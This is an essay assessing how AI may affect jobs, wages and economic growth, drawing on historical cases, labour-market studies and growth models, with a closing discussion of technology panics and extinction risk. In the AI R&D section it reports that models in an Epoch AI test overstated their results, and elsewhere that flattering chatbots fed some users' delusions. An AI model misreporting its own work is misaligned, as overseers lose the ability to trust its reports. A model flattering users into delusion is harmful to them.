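Working hours, earnings and occupations each changed differently. The British working year grew by at least a fifth between the mid-eighteenth century and 1830, according to Hans-Joachim Voth, who used court witnesses' accounts of what they had been doing at particular times. Weekly hours later fell, though much less than Keynes expected. Britain's handloom weavers lost most of their earnings after power looms arrived, but many kept weaving for decades, so they were poor but not unemployed. The share of American workers in farming fell from about 40 percent in 1900 to about 2 percent in 2000. This left no permanent mass unemployment, partly because it took a century and farmers' children could choose other work.

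The historical record supports a forecast about unemployment over several decades, but it is much less reassuring about wages or about what happens to people already in the affected jobs.

### How new work replaced the old

Economists often explain the record by treating each job as a bundle of tasks. *Position* (Lee, 2026) describes three effects of automation in this framework. Machines take over some tasks, which reduces the demand for labor. They also make production cheaper, so people buy more, and workers are still needed for the remaining tasks. Finally, firms create new tasks, some of which go to people.

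The second effect can be strong. The number of jobs in an industry is its output multiplied by the labor needed for each unit. If machines halve the labor per unit, output must double to keep employment the same. The economist James Bessen found that machines removed 98 percent of the labor needed to weave a yard of cloth in nineteenth-century America, yet the number of weavers grew. Cloth had been so expensive that people bought far more of it as the price fell. By the twentieth century most people had plenty of cloth, and further automation reduced employment in textiles.

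New tasks help workers only if people can do them better or more cheaply than machines. If AI can do an hour's worth of a person's work for $2, an employer who doesn't care who does it won't pay a person much more than that. People may still find work even if AI is better at everything, because there may not be enough computing power for AI to do all the work, and the available power would be used first for the tasks where AI's advantage is largest. This argument, based on the principle of comparative advantage, doesn't set a lower limit on wages.

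In the past, this condition was easy to meet. A power loom couldn't keep accounts, so people could still work as accountants however good looms became. Whether the condition remains easy to meet depends on how many kinds of work one AI system can do and how quickly it can learn a new kind.

### Bank tellers after the cash machine

People who expect AI to create as many jobs as it destroys often cite American bank tellers. Banks installed about 400,000 cash machines, mostly from the 1980s on, yet the number of tellers rose from about 500,000 in 1980 to about 550,000 in 2010. Bessen explained that the machines cut the average urban branch from 20 tellers to 13 between 1988 and 2004. Branches became cheaper to run, so banks increased the number of urban branches by 43 percent. Tellers also spent less time counting cash and more time selling loans and other services.

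By Bessen's figures, 100 urban branches with 2,000 tellers became 143 branches with about 1,860. The new branches replaced most, but not quite all, of the teller jobs lost in cities. States and then Congress had also relaxed the rules on where banks could open branches, which gave banks another reason to expand. Some versions of the story therefore give the cash machine too much credit.

The number of tellers then fell to about 350,000 by 2023, as customers began to bank by phone and banks closed branches. Katherine Townsend Kiernan, in the Burning Glass Institute's *The Case of the Vanishing Teller*, reports that banks are replacing tellers with hybrid roles that demand more digital and problem-solving skill, which is bad news for workers without degrees.

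Cash machines took over one of a teller's tasks, but they also created work for tellers by making branches cheaper to run. That stopped when customers began banking by phone instead of visiting a branch. A forecaster in 2010 who expected thirty years of stable teller employment to continue would have been wrong within a decade. She could have seen why by asking what the jobs still depended on, which was customers coming into branches.

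### Working horses

Horses are the usual counterexample. Clark notes in *A Farewell to Alms* (2007) that the number of working horses in Britain peaked at 3.25 million in 1901, long after steam engines and railways had spread. Railways replaced horses on long journeys but brought more goods and passengers to stations, and horses carried them the rest of the way. By 1924 Britain had fewer than two million working horses. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million by 1960.

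Horses stayed in work through a century of steam power because steam engines were too heavy and expensive for most farm work and short trips. Petrol engines removed that limitation, so someone in 1900 who expected horses to survive the motor truck because they had survived steam would have been wrong. As Clark points out, there was always some wage at which horses could have stayed in work, but that wage no longer covered their feed.

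The comparison between workers and horses fails in several ways. People used horses mostly for their power to pull or carry, while human workers do thousands of kinds of work and can learn others. Owners also stopped breeding horses when they had no use for them. Unlike horses, people own property and can vote, and customers sometimes want a person to serve them.

One of these differences, ownership, protects people's income rather than their jobs, since someone who owns shares in an AI company may become rich without having a job. Voters could protect jobs directly, for instance by requiring that doctors or judges be human. But people stayed employed when horses did not mainly because they could move to work that engines couldn't do. The horse comparison is weak as long as people can keep doing this, and it would become much stronger if AI could do most of the new work too.

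### Frey and Osborne's 47 percent

In *The Future of Employment* (2013), Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford estimated that 47 percent of American jobs were at high risk of automation, meaning a probability above 70 percent. They asked machine learning researchers to judge whether computers could do each of 70 occupations. They then fitted a statistical model to predict those answers from how much dexterity, creativity and social skill each occupation required, and applied it to 702 occupations.

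Frey and Osborne wrote that nearly half of all jobs could become automatable, "perhaps over the next decade or two", and said they weren't estimating how many of them employers would actually automate. People often cite the figure as a forecast that those jobs would disappear. American payrolls grew from about 136 million jobs in 2013 to nearly 160 million in 2025, which refutes that forecast but not Frey and Osborne's claim.

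Their estimate also depends on treating each occupation as a single unit. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016) used data on what individual workers did and estimated that 9 percent of American jobs were at high risk, because many people in occupations classed as automatable also do tasks that are hard to automate. The two studies relied on similar judgments about technology, so most of the gap between 47 and 9 percent comes from whether they assessed whole occupations or individual workers' jobs.

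The ranking of occupations is easier to test, and it looks doubtful. Frey and Osborne gave accountants and auditors a 94 percent chance of being automatable, but the number of people in those jobs has grown since. They gave writers and applications software developers 4 percent, and these are now among the occupations where people use AI most. They expected creative work to be one of the last things computers could do, which was reasonable given the technology in 2013 but turned out to be wrong as the technology changed.

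### Young workers in exposed occupations

The most detailed evidence about current AI comes from the ADP payroll records behind Stanford's jobs dashboard. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) follows between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. It ranks occupations by how many of their tasks language models could do or help with.

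They find no widespread loss of jobs. Employment in their sample grew by about 6 percent between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, and by about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

For workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Employment of young workers in exposed occupations is therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with that of their peers (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The gap was 15 percent in July 2025. It comes mainly from less hiring, and it is largest where people use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help with them. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

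Brynjolfsson and colleagues say these are descriptive facts, not estimates of what AI caused. The pattern remains when they exclude technology firms and control for interest rates and remote work, but it shrinks when they control for education. Some of the divergence began before generative AI, and the gap is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. But the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and a general slump in office work would not obviously leave older workers in the same occupations unaffected.

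The Census Bureau working paper *You're (not) Hired*, which uses government payroll records, also finds that employment of people aged 22 to 24 fell by 12 percent over ten quarters in the combinations of industry and state most exposed to AI. But hiring there fell immediately after ChatGPT's launch, which counts against the AI explanation because few firms could have reorganized their work around a chatbot within a few months.

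Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked instead at unemployment. They found no significant rise among recent graduates in the summer of 2026, compared either with earlier summers or with other workers. Including people who wanted a job but weren't looking didn't change the result. Both findings can be true, because a graduate who can't get a programming job may take one in a shop, which lowers employment in exposed occupations without raising unemployment.

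### Evidence from Denmark and from the mix of jobs

Comparing exposed and unexposed occupations can't show whether the firms that hire fewer young people are the ones using AI. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, tested this more directly by linking surveys about chatbot use to Danish government records of pay and hours. They compared how pay and hours changed for workers whose employers encouraged chatbot use and for similar workers whose employers did not. They found no effect on earnings or hours in any occupation and could rule out effects larger than 1 percent. The revised version of the paper rules out effects above 2 percent after two years, including in early-career jobs.

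In their review of this research, Karger and colleagues note that early-career employment in exposed occupations has also declined in Denmark, but firms that adopted AI didn't account for the decline. This is the best evidence against blaming AI for the American gap, but it isn't conclusive. A firm that hasn't adopted AI may still put off hiring if it expects to need fewer people soon or is losing business to a competitor that uses AI. Comparing adopters with other firms misses both effects.

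The Danish workers saved an average of about 3 percent of their time, or an hour in a 37-hour week. Few employers would dismiss anyone over an hour a week, so one would expect chatbots of that quality to have an effect near zero. The result is little evidence of what systems that can finish a whole project would do. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) still finds effects close to zero on pay and hours, although most employers in exposed occupations have introduced chatbots and many workers have new AI-related tasks. This fits the history of electric motors, which changed how factories worked long before the effects appeared in the statistics.

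In Yale Budget Lab's *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025), Martha Gimbel and colleagues examined how quickly the mix of occupations was changing across the whole American labor market. It was changing slightly faster than in the past, but the difference began before AI was widespread. Occupations' exposure to AI had no visible relation to changes in employment. The researchers explain the work in Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*, which covers the first 33 months after ChatGPT's launch.

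This contradicts the ADP result less than it seems to. If workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations make up 3 percent of all employment, a 19 percent shortfall among them is less than 0.6 percent of all jobs, which would be very hard to see in the national mix. The Yale data also end about a year before the latest ADP figures.

### The missing white-collar jobs

In November 2026, the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labor market, and the group RAISE US reported that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its earlier trend implied. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that white-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers say employers mostly hired fewer people rather than laying workers off. In industries that use AI widely, the share of job postings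 at entry level was 3 to 8 percent below its average since 2021.

The fall of 700,000 is a count, but the 1.5 million is the gap between today's actual 31.9 million jobs and the roughly 33.4 million projected by extending the 2005–2019 trend. The whole gap disappears if white-collar employment would have grown about 0.7 percentage points a year more slowly than that trend after 2019 for reasons unrelated to AI. Levanon, the institute's chief economist, gives a different total in *Three Million Missing Jobs*, an article on five large office industries. He argues that the right comparison is with a world in which generative AI never arrived. Nobody can observe that world, so every such estimate depends on the trend chosen to represent it.

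The researchers accept that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom could also explain part of the shortfall. The decline in these sectors started long before AI threatened many jobs, according to Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026). The decline is still unusual, because these sectors normally add jobs steadily outside recessions.

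If AI were replacing these workers, firms should be producing as much with fewer people. In *Frozen job ladder*, economists at the Canadian bank RBC say it is too early to declare a structural break. They would expect one to bring productivity growth above 3 percent a year, as computers and the internet did. But an effect limited to entry-level office work would be slow to show up in national productivity.

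AI has probably reduced the hiring of young people in some occupations, though nobody has measured by how much. The evidence that AI has reduced total employment is very weak. Other sectors have so far added several times as many jobs as white-collar work has lost, which fits the historical pattern of job growth in some sectors offsetting losses in others.

### Whether AI is reaching the mechanism

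Employment figures show what employers have already done. Measuring how much paid work AI can complete without people helps show whether people will still have an advantage in new tasks. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) measured this using 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video animation and game development, which had taken professionals about 29 hours each on average. Human judges decided whether a client would find the AI's version at least as good as the professional's.

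In October 2025 the best AI agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for its model Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21 percent each for an earlier Claude model and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

A rise of this kind can affect employers suddenly, even if AI improves gradually. Suppose a freelancer charges $600 for a project, an attempt by AI costs $20, and someone charges $60 to check it. If the attempt fails, the client hires the freelancer after all. The average cost of trying AI first is then

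20 + 60 + (1 − success rate) × 600

| AI's success rate | Average cost of trying AI first | Compared with $600 for the freelancer |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | $665 | 11% more |
| 21% | $554 | 8% less |
| 41.3% | $432 | 28% less |

With these invented costs, trying AI first saves money only if it succeeds more than about 13 percent of the time. Below that threshold, the success rate could rise fivefold without giving any client a reason to use AI, and employment data would show no effect. This is one reason studies of 2023 and 2024 chatbots are a poor guide to the effects of 2026 agents.

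In the same example, human work per project, including the checking, falls by 31 percent at the highest success rate. To keep the total amount of human work the same, clients would have to respond to a 28 percent price cut by ordering about 46 percent more projects. Demand for cloth rose enough to offset the labor saved in the nineteenth century. Demand for animation might do the same, but demand for tax returns probably won't.

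The index can't be used to predict how many jobs will be lost. It leaves out work that requires talking to the client, cooperating in a team or being physically present, which covers much of what people do in ordinary jobs. Even the best model fails on most of the projects. Lee also stresses that what AI can do differs from what firms use it for, because firms have to redesign jobs and may face rules, costs or reluctant staff.

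AI's improvement is still more worrying than an equally large improvement in looms or cash machines. One system got better at many kinds of work at once, including the creative work that Frey and Osborne considered safe. If firms invent a new kind of computer-based task next year, the same system may be able to do it soon afterwards. The creation of new tasks for people does not seem to have stopped keeping them employed yet, but AI is starting to take on such tasks, which earlier machines did not do.

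### Employment forecasts for two, ten and twenty-five years

For national unemployment and labor force participation, a good forecast over the next year or two is no change, with the usual allowance for a recession, because total employment has been stable through four years of rapid AI progress and firms reorganize slowly. For young workers in exposed occupations, extending the recent trend is better than assuming no change. The gap in the ADP data widened by about four points in the year to June 2026. If it widens slightly more slowly from here, it will reach 22 or 23 percent by mid-2027. If offices start hiring again after interest rates fall, there would be reason to lower that forecast and to doubt that AI was the main cause of the gap.

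Over about ten years, a forecaster can expect large movements between occupations but can't be nearly as confident about the total number of jobs. Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Workforce in motion*, a report from the consulting firm McKinsey, that about 11 million Americans may have to change occupation over the decade, with a range of 6 to 16 million. They think the economy could still create more jobs than automation replaces, but that only one in seven of these workers could move with little or no retraining. That is about 1.1 million changes of occupation a year, which looks manageable when American employers hire roughly 5 million people a month. Retraining may be harder to manage, and given the British record, wages seem worth watching at least as closely as unemployment.

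Some forecasts require a much faster break. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggested in 2025 that AI could push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within five years. With a labor force of about 170 million, even 10 percent means 17 million unemployed, about 10 million more than when he spoke. White-collar employment has fallen by 0.7 million in three and a half years. The employment data so far give no reason to expect unemployment that high by 2030. A forecaster should put the probability well below a half, but the jump in the Remote Labor Index is a good reason not to put it near zero.

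The claim that AI will not cause lasting mass unemployment over the next 25 years is sound only as a conditional forecast. If people remain better or cheaper than AI at a large share of the work that others will pay for, the historical record is a good reason to expect most of them to have jobs. If they don't, that record comes from a different situation, and what happened to horses is a better precedent than what happened to weavers. The surveyed economists forecast 55 percent labor force participation in 2050 if AI progresses rapidly, which lies between these cases and could turn out to be far from both.

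Several developments would justify giving up the short-range forecast of no change before unemployment rises:

- Experienced workers in exposed occupations start to fall behind as young ones have.
- Employment falls in occupations where people mainly use AI as an assistant.
- Firms that adopt AI cut hiring more than similar firms that don't, which the Danish studies have not found.
- People who lose office jobs take longer to find new ones, or accept much lower pay.
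- New occupations appear, and employers hand the work to AI within a year or two.

The last of these would be the most serious, because it would mean that new tasks were no longer replacing lost work. It is also the hardest to detect, since official lists of occupations take years to add new ones.

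## Testing claims about AI, growth and danger

Even if most people remain in work, AI could change how fast the economy grows or do great harm. Some people expect growth to stay near its trend because earlier technologies spread slowly. Others expect growth to accelerate sharply because AI could take over research. Some dismiss the dangers of AI because people exaggerated those of earlier technologies. Each of these claims relies on a different part of the historical record.

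### The case for slow adoption

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best case that economic growth will stay near its trend. A "normal" technology in their sense can be as important as electricity. They divide progress into four stages: researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, people start using the products, and organizations and laws change to make good use of them. Each stage has its own speed limits, so a sudden advance in the first does little for the economy until the others catch up, which they expect to take decades.

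Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor collected about 50 uses of statistical prediction in decisions about individuals, such as predicting who is likely to commit another crime, and found that most still relied on decades-old methods. The health records company Epic did sell hospitals a more complex tool for predicting sepsis. It looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of the cases in hospitals. Its inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which revealed the answer in testing.

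AI systems can also take a long time to learn from experience outside a computer. The program AlphaZero mastered chess in hours by playing against itself, while self-driving cars took more than two decades. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss two reasons for such delays: developers have to wait for real failures to learn from, and people may not want to be test subjects.

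Many office workers use AI, but only for a small part of their work. Bick, Blandin and Deming's *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* reports that 45 percent of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI in late 2024, but that it assisted with only 1 to 7 percent of work hours. The paper also reports that workers took up AI faster than the personal computer, counting from each technology's first mass-market product. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that computers were expensive, while anyone can try a chatbot for free. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they add that almost a year after ChatGPT's "thinking" models came out, less than 1 percent of users used one on any given day.

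Their more recent position allows for more capable AI. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. But they still think people and organizations will determine how fast society changes. In their example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years. They want researchers to ask how trials could become faster instead of simply accepting the delay.

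That is sensible policy, but if governments and firms work hard to remove the bottlenecks, a forecaster can't assume that AI will take as long to spread as electricity did.

### One formula and two forecasts

*The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) estimates AI's effect on growth using Hulten's theorem. Under this theorem, if a technology makes some of the economy's work cheaper, overall productivity rises by roughly that work's share of output times the percentage cost saving. For example, if tasks that make up 5 percent of the economy become 20 percent cheaper, productivity rises by about 1 percent.

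Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, used the same formula as Acemoglu and got about ten times the gain. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* sets out their inputs and Acemoglu's side by side.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP that comes from tasks AI could affect | 20% | 60% |
| Share of those tasks where using AI would pay | 23% | 50% |
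| Labor cost saved on each task | 27% | 40% |
| Labor's share of the cost | 53.5% | 57% |

Multiplying each column gives the gain in total factor productivity over ten years:

Acemoglu: 0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0066, or 0.66 percent

Aghion and Bunel: 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.57 = 0.068, or 6.8 percent

That is 0.07 points of extra growth a year in one case and 0.68 in the other. No input differs by more than a factor of three, but the differences all go in the same direction and multiply.

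Acemoglu's 23 percent is the easiest input to criticize. It comes from a study of where computer vision would save money at the prices of the time, so using it for a ten-year forecast assumes that AI won't get cheaper. Aghion and Bunel assume that computing costs fall by 22 percent a year, which raises the share to about 50 percent. Their 60 percent for exposure is less secure, because it comes from a study of the abilities that jobs require and measures a share of tasks, which they assume is close to the share of GDP.

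The disagreement over savings is about whether to include one experiment. Acemoglu averaged gains of 14 percent for customer service workers and 40 percent for people doing writing tasks. Aghion and Bunel used a later figure of 25 percent for customer service and added a study in which programmers gained 56 percent. Acemoglu had left out that study because its programming task was so narrow.

The survey of AI use offers a rough check on Acemoglu's forecast. In late 2024, workers reported savings equal to 1.4 percent of all work hours. Multiplying that by labor's share of the cost gives a gain of almost 0.8 percent, which already exceeds his forecast for the whole decade. The true gain so far could be much smaller, because workers estimated the savings themselves and saving an hour raises output only if they spend it on more work. Even so, Acemoglu's figure looks too low, and the OECD's estimate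 of 0.25 to 0.6 points a year in *Miracle or Myth?* seems more reasonable.

Aghion and Bunel also used two precedents to forecast AI's effect on productivity growth. Growth in output per hour in Europe rose from 1.8 percent a year before the First World War to 3.1 percent between 1921 and 1932, when factories were adopting electricity, and then fell to 1.4 percent. In the United States it rose from 1.4 to 2.2 percent during the computer boom and then fell to 1.0 percent. AI should therefore add 1.3 percentage points to annual growth for about a decade if it resembles electricity, or 0.8 points if it resembles computers. This method attributes the whole increase to one technology and uses only two cases, both chosen because growth sped up.

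None of these forecasts comes close to an economic explosion, and the formula could not produce one. Even if AI could do every task, were always profitable to use, and cut labor costs to zero, Aghion and Bunel's version would give a gain of 57 percent over ten years, or less than 5 percent a year. That isn't a serious estimate, because Hulten's theorem is an approximation for small changes, but it shows that the formula counts only one round of savings. As Aghion and Bunel point out, the formula leaves out any effect of AI on the pace of research, so a low result is not evidence against an explosion that starts with research.

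The claim that growth will stay near its trend therefore depends mainly on how fast organizations change. Better AI models alone wouldn't refute it, and Narayanan and Kapoor say news of a breakthrough shouldn't make anyone more skeptical of their view. But a forecaster should give up the claim if American productivity growth stays above 4 percent for three or four years. Adding Aghion and Bunel's 0.68 points to last year's 2.1 percent gives only about 2.8. An earlier warning would be a jump in the share of work hours that AI saves, say from 1.4 to 10 percent within two years, or rapid adoption in hospitals and courts, where Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to be slowest.

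They also made one testable prediction about capability, that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams, at forecasting geopolitical events. By summer 2026 the best AI systems roughly matched professional forecasters. The prediction has held so far, but if AI takes a clear lead in the next year or two, that would count against their view that people are already close to the limit of what anyone can predict.

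### How research could speed itself up

Tom Davidson set out the case for a sharp acceleration in a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy. He defined explosive growth as growth in world output of more than 30 percent a year, and asked whether it could happen by 2100. His main argument has four steps:

1. New ideas raise output, because people can make more from the same land, labor and machines.
2. For most of history, higher output fed more people, and more people had more ideas. This loop made growth speed up.
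3. Around 1880, people in the richest countries began having fewer children as they grew richer. Output no longer produced more people, the loop broke, and growth settled at a fairly steady rate.
4. If AI can do research as well as people can, society can spend its extra output on more AI researchers. More ideas then lead to more output, more AI systems and more ideas again.

Whether the new loop accelerates depends on how fast ideas get harder to find. Suppose AI systems do all the research on improving AI, and doubling their efficiency lets the same computers run twice as many of these AI researchers. The first doubling takes 12 months. If each doubling needs 1.5 times as much research as the one before, the second takes 9 months and the third less than 7, and in theory infinitely many doublings fit into four years. If each needs three times as much research, the second takes 18 months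 and the third 27, so progress slows. Spending more on computers would also add researchers and could keep the loop accelerating even in this case, but chip factories take years to build.

Any work that AI can't do also limits the loop. If people still have to do 10 percent of the research and AI does the rest instantly, research becomes ten times as fast. If they have to do half, it becomes only twice as fast. The same limit applies to production, so AI that is very good at most tasks could still have only a moderate effect on growth.

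Davidson discusses this objection and several others, including that growth of 30 percent a year is far outside anything on record, that no part of the economy showed it when he wrote, and that the models that predict it also predict infinite output. He found some of these partly convincing and concluded that explosive growth was plausible but far from certain. His colleague Ajeya Cotra was more confident. She estimated about a 50 percent chance by 2050, and 80 percent by 2100, that AI would be able to make the world economy grow by 20 to 30 percent a year.

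In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed nine objections to the idea that AI will cause explosive growth, and judged that most would probably not prevent it. They took regulation and physical bottlenecks in production most seriously, and put the odds of explosive growth this century at about even. These are personal judgments that depend on how much weight each person gives to an untested theory.

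Economists who forecast long-run growth gave far lower odds. In the survey Open Philanthropy relied on, every expert was 90 percent sure that income per person would grow by less than 5 percent a year on average until 2100. But the survey gave them only twentieth-century data and had no questions about extreme outcomes. Its results therefore show what economists expect if growth keeps working as it has, but are weaker evidence about whether it will.

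Davidson's theory doesn't support a forecast of steady 2 percent growth either. He gives about 75 percent probability to a group of models in which growth has stayed steady because the number of researchers kept rising. These models predict that as population growth slows, the number of researchers will grow more slowly, and so will incomes. If these models are right, AI researchers could instead raise growth enormously, and growth would stay at 2 percent only if something offset the slowdown without pushing growth much higher.

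### Whether the loop has started

The evidence on whether AI is already speeding up its own development is mixed. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research. METR had access to internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check its reasoning.

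A month earlier, the research group Epoch AI had tested whether models could do the inventive part of the work. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), the group asked models to find a training method as good as one that people had recently invented and that the models had not seen. After experiments that cost thousands of dollars, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Both models also overstated their results. Newer models did better, but they already knew about the method. Kapoor and colleagues report a similar failure, in which expert reviewers firmly rejected research papers written by AI agents.

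Both findings can be true. METR measured how fast a company with many human researchers improved its models, and Epoch AI measured what models could invent without those researchers. AI could double the pace of research by writing code and running experiments while people still supply most of the good ideas. METR's estimate also concerns well-specified tasks. Kapoor and colleagues agree that AI has improved rapidly on such tasks, but they see a growing gap between them and open-ended ones.

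METR's finding is better evidence on whether AI research has sped up, because it covers the whole research process as it happens in a leading company. Epoch AI's finding is more relevant to whether the speed-up can continue without people, though it covers only one task, and AI companies have stronger unreleased models.

A doubling in pace also isn't enough to show that the loop is accelerating, because researchers who adopt a very useful tool would speed up once and then stay at the new pace. In an accelerating loop, the pace would double again, and then again in less time, without an equally large increase in spending on computers and staff. If the pace stays near twice the old rate through 2027 while the models keep improving, that would be good evidence that people or computing power are limiting it.

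An economic explosion requires more than rapid AI research. AI would also have to replace people in most of production, and this is the step most likely to fail. If AI researchers became far more capable but output in the industries that used them most still grew at ordinary rates for several years, a forecaster should sharply lower the probability they assign to 30 percent growth.

### From what AI can do to what it changes

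Many forecasts of explosive growth begin with a graph of AI capabilities. METR's best-known measure is the length of task that an AI system can complete half the time, where length is how long the task takes skilled people. The tasks are mostly in software. A simple extrapolation has this length doubling every five to seven months, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026). If it doubles every six months and AI systems can do one-hour tasks today, systems in three years would do 64-hour tasks.

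This is a trend in a technology, and it is weak evidence by itself about wages, growth or safety, partly because employers usually need more than a 50 percent success rate. A system that succeeds half the time on eight-hour tasks, and is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in any minute of the work, would reach 99 percent reliability only on tasks of about seven minutes. If the trend continued, reaching that reliability on eight-hour tasks would take roughly six more doublings, or three years. The need for reliability could therefore delay the effects by several years, but it wouldn't explain a delay of several decades.

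Another problem is that much professional work has no clear right answer, which makes it harder for companies to measure how well AI does it. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay gives the example of GPT-4, which reportedly scored in the top tenth on the bar exam. The exam mostly tests knowledge of law, while a lawyer also has to decide which argument to make for a particular client.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) separates capability, deployment and social transformation for these reasons. It cites a large survey of AI researchers whose median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labor. That 69-year gap is too large to use as an estimate of how long adoption takes, because the answers were very sensitive to the question. Between one round of the survey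 and the next, the first date had moved 13 years earlier and the second 48 years earlier, and changing the wording could move a date by 10 to 15 years.

Daniel Kokotajlo's forecasts were also more accurate about technology than about its effects. In 2021 he predicted what AI would be like in 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor, who disagree with him about most things, call his predictions about the technology "eerily accurate". They say his predictions about its social effects were mostly in the wrong direction, and that he has conceded this. The novelists whose predictions Karnofsky examined also did better on technology than on society.

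Forecasting the effects of AI from what people use it for today is just as risky. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, argues that Acemoglu made this mistake. Acemoglu's inputs describe a cheaper and better version of existing language models, but over ten years AI is likely to learn tasks that it can't yet do. In 2016 the AI researcher Andrew Ng published a table of what AI could do, which didn't include programming, mathematics, answering questions or generating images. Economists then described AI as a machine for making predictions, shortly before systems appeared that could write and draw.

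For tasks that AI can't do yet, Erdil uses the human brain as a reference point. He assumes that finding algorithms as good as the brain's will take more computing than has already been spent on AI, perhaps 10^26 to 10^30 operations, but no more than 10^45, the most that evolution could have used. If every factor of ten in that range is equally likely, a thousandfold increase in computing by 2030 covers 3 of the remaining 15 to 19 factors, which gives a 16 to 20 percent chance of finding such algorithms by then. Erdil halves his figure of 20 percent because the model might be wrong, then says the true chance is significantly higher because developers can make up for worse algorithms with more computing.

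The calculation shows that human-level AI by 2030 was not absurd, but the range is so wide that the exact percentage means little. Erdil also uses only examples where people expected too little of AI. But he is right that a count of current uses can't include the uses that would matter most for growth.

Holden Karnofsky makes a related argument for forecasting from causes before their effects appear. A pot of water shows no bubbles as it warms from 70 to 150 degrees Fahrenheit, but someone with a thermometer can tell that it will soon boil. In January 2020 most hospitals were still quiet, but people who followed the growth in COVID-19 cases could see that this might not last. Karnofsky thinks forecasters should likewise follow causes such as the size and cost of AI models.

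Nobody knows how large or capable an AI system must be to transform the economy, but a forecaster can sometimes work out the threshold for narrower effects. In the freelance example, clients would save money by trying AI first once it succeeded on about 13 percent of projects, and anyone could have calculated that figure before any client switched. A capability trend is most useful for predicting when AI will reach a threshold like this one. The forecaster then needs a separate estimate of how quickly people will respond.

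### Past panics

People who dismiss the dangers of AI often point to earlier scares. The psychologist Amy Orben describes several in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020). In 1941 an American doctor reported that more than half of the children she studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films. Parents and politicians later had similar worries about television, video games and smartphones. If most of these fears were exaggerated, the base rate seems to favor ignoring the next one.

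This reference class consists mostly of fears about what children watch, read or play, which have little in common with fears about a machine that people can't control. It will also contain few justified fears, because people usually call a fear a "panic" only if they think it was exaggerated. A list of warnings about industrial products would give a different result. For example, public health experts correctly warned against leaded gasoline in 1925, but the United States didn't fully ban it in cars until 1996.

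Orben's own argument is that evidence arrives slowly. Each time a new technology alarms people, politicians ask scientists for answers, and the scientists start almost from scratch. By the time they have good evidence, children have moved on to another technology and the cycle begins again. This is a reason to doubt early reassurance as well as early alarm.

In the short history of AI chatbots, people have overestimated some harms and missed others. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* notes that many people expected AI to manipulate elections, but by 2025 this had not happened on the scale they feared. Most observers, however, had failed to predict that people would form relationships with chatbots, or that flattering chatbots would feed some users' delusions. A forecaster who learned only that specific fears often don't come true could easily underestimate the total harm.

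### Dangers without a precedent

The historical argument is much weaker when applied to human extinction. As with nuclear war, only survivors can look back, so anyone who reviews past technologies will find that none caused extinction, whatever the risk was.

Survival is still some evidence of safety. Suppose people have invented 100 powerful technologies. If each had a 10 percent chance of causing extinction, the chance of surviving them all would be about 0.003 percent, so the average risk was almost certainly lower than that. But if each had a 1 percent chance, the chance of surviving them all would be about 37 percent. The record therefore can't rule out a risk of 1 percent per technology, which would be alarmingly high. It also covers only tools that did nothing without people, so it would be weak evidence about AI systems that could act on their own.

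Critics of AI risk reasonably object that no evidence can count against the fear if people answer every precedent by saying that AI will be different. When critics point out that people have kept control of powerful institutions and dangerous machines, those who fear AI answer that a superintelligent system will be too capable to control. They also say that such a system will find a way around the practical limits on AI research. Nobody can refute these answers, because they are about a future system that nobody can examine.

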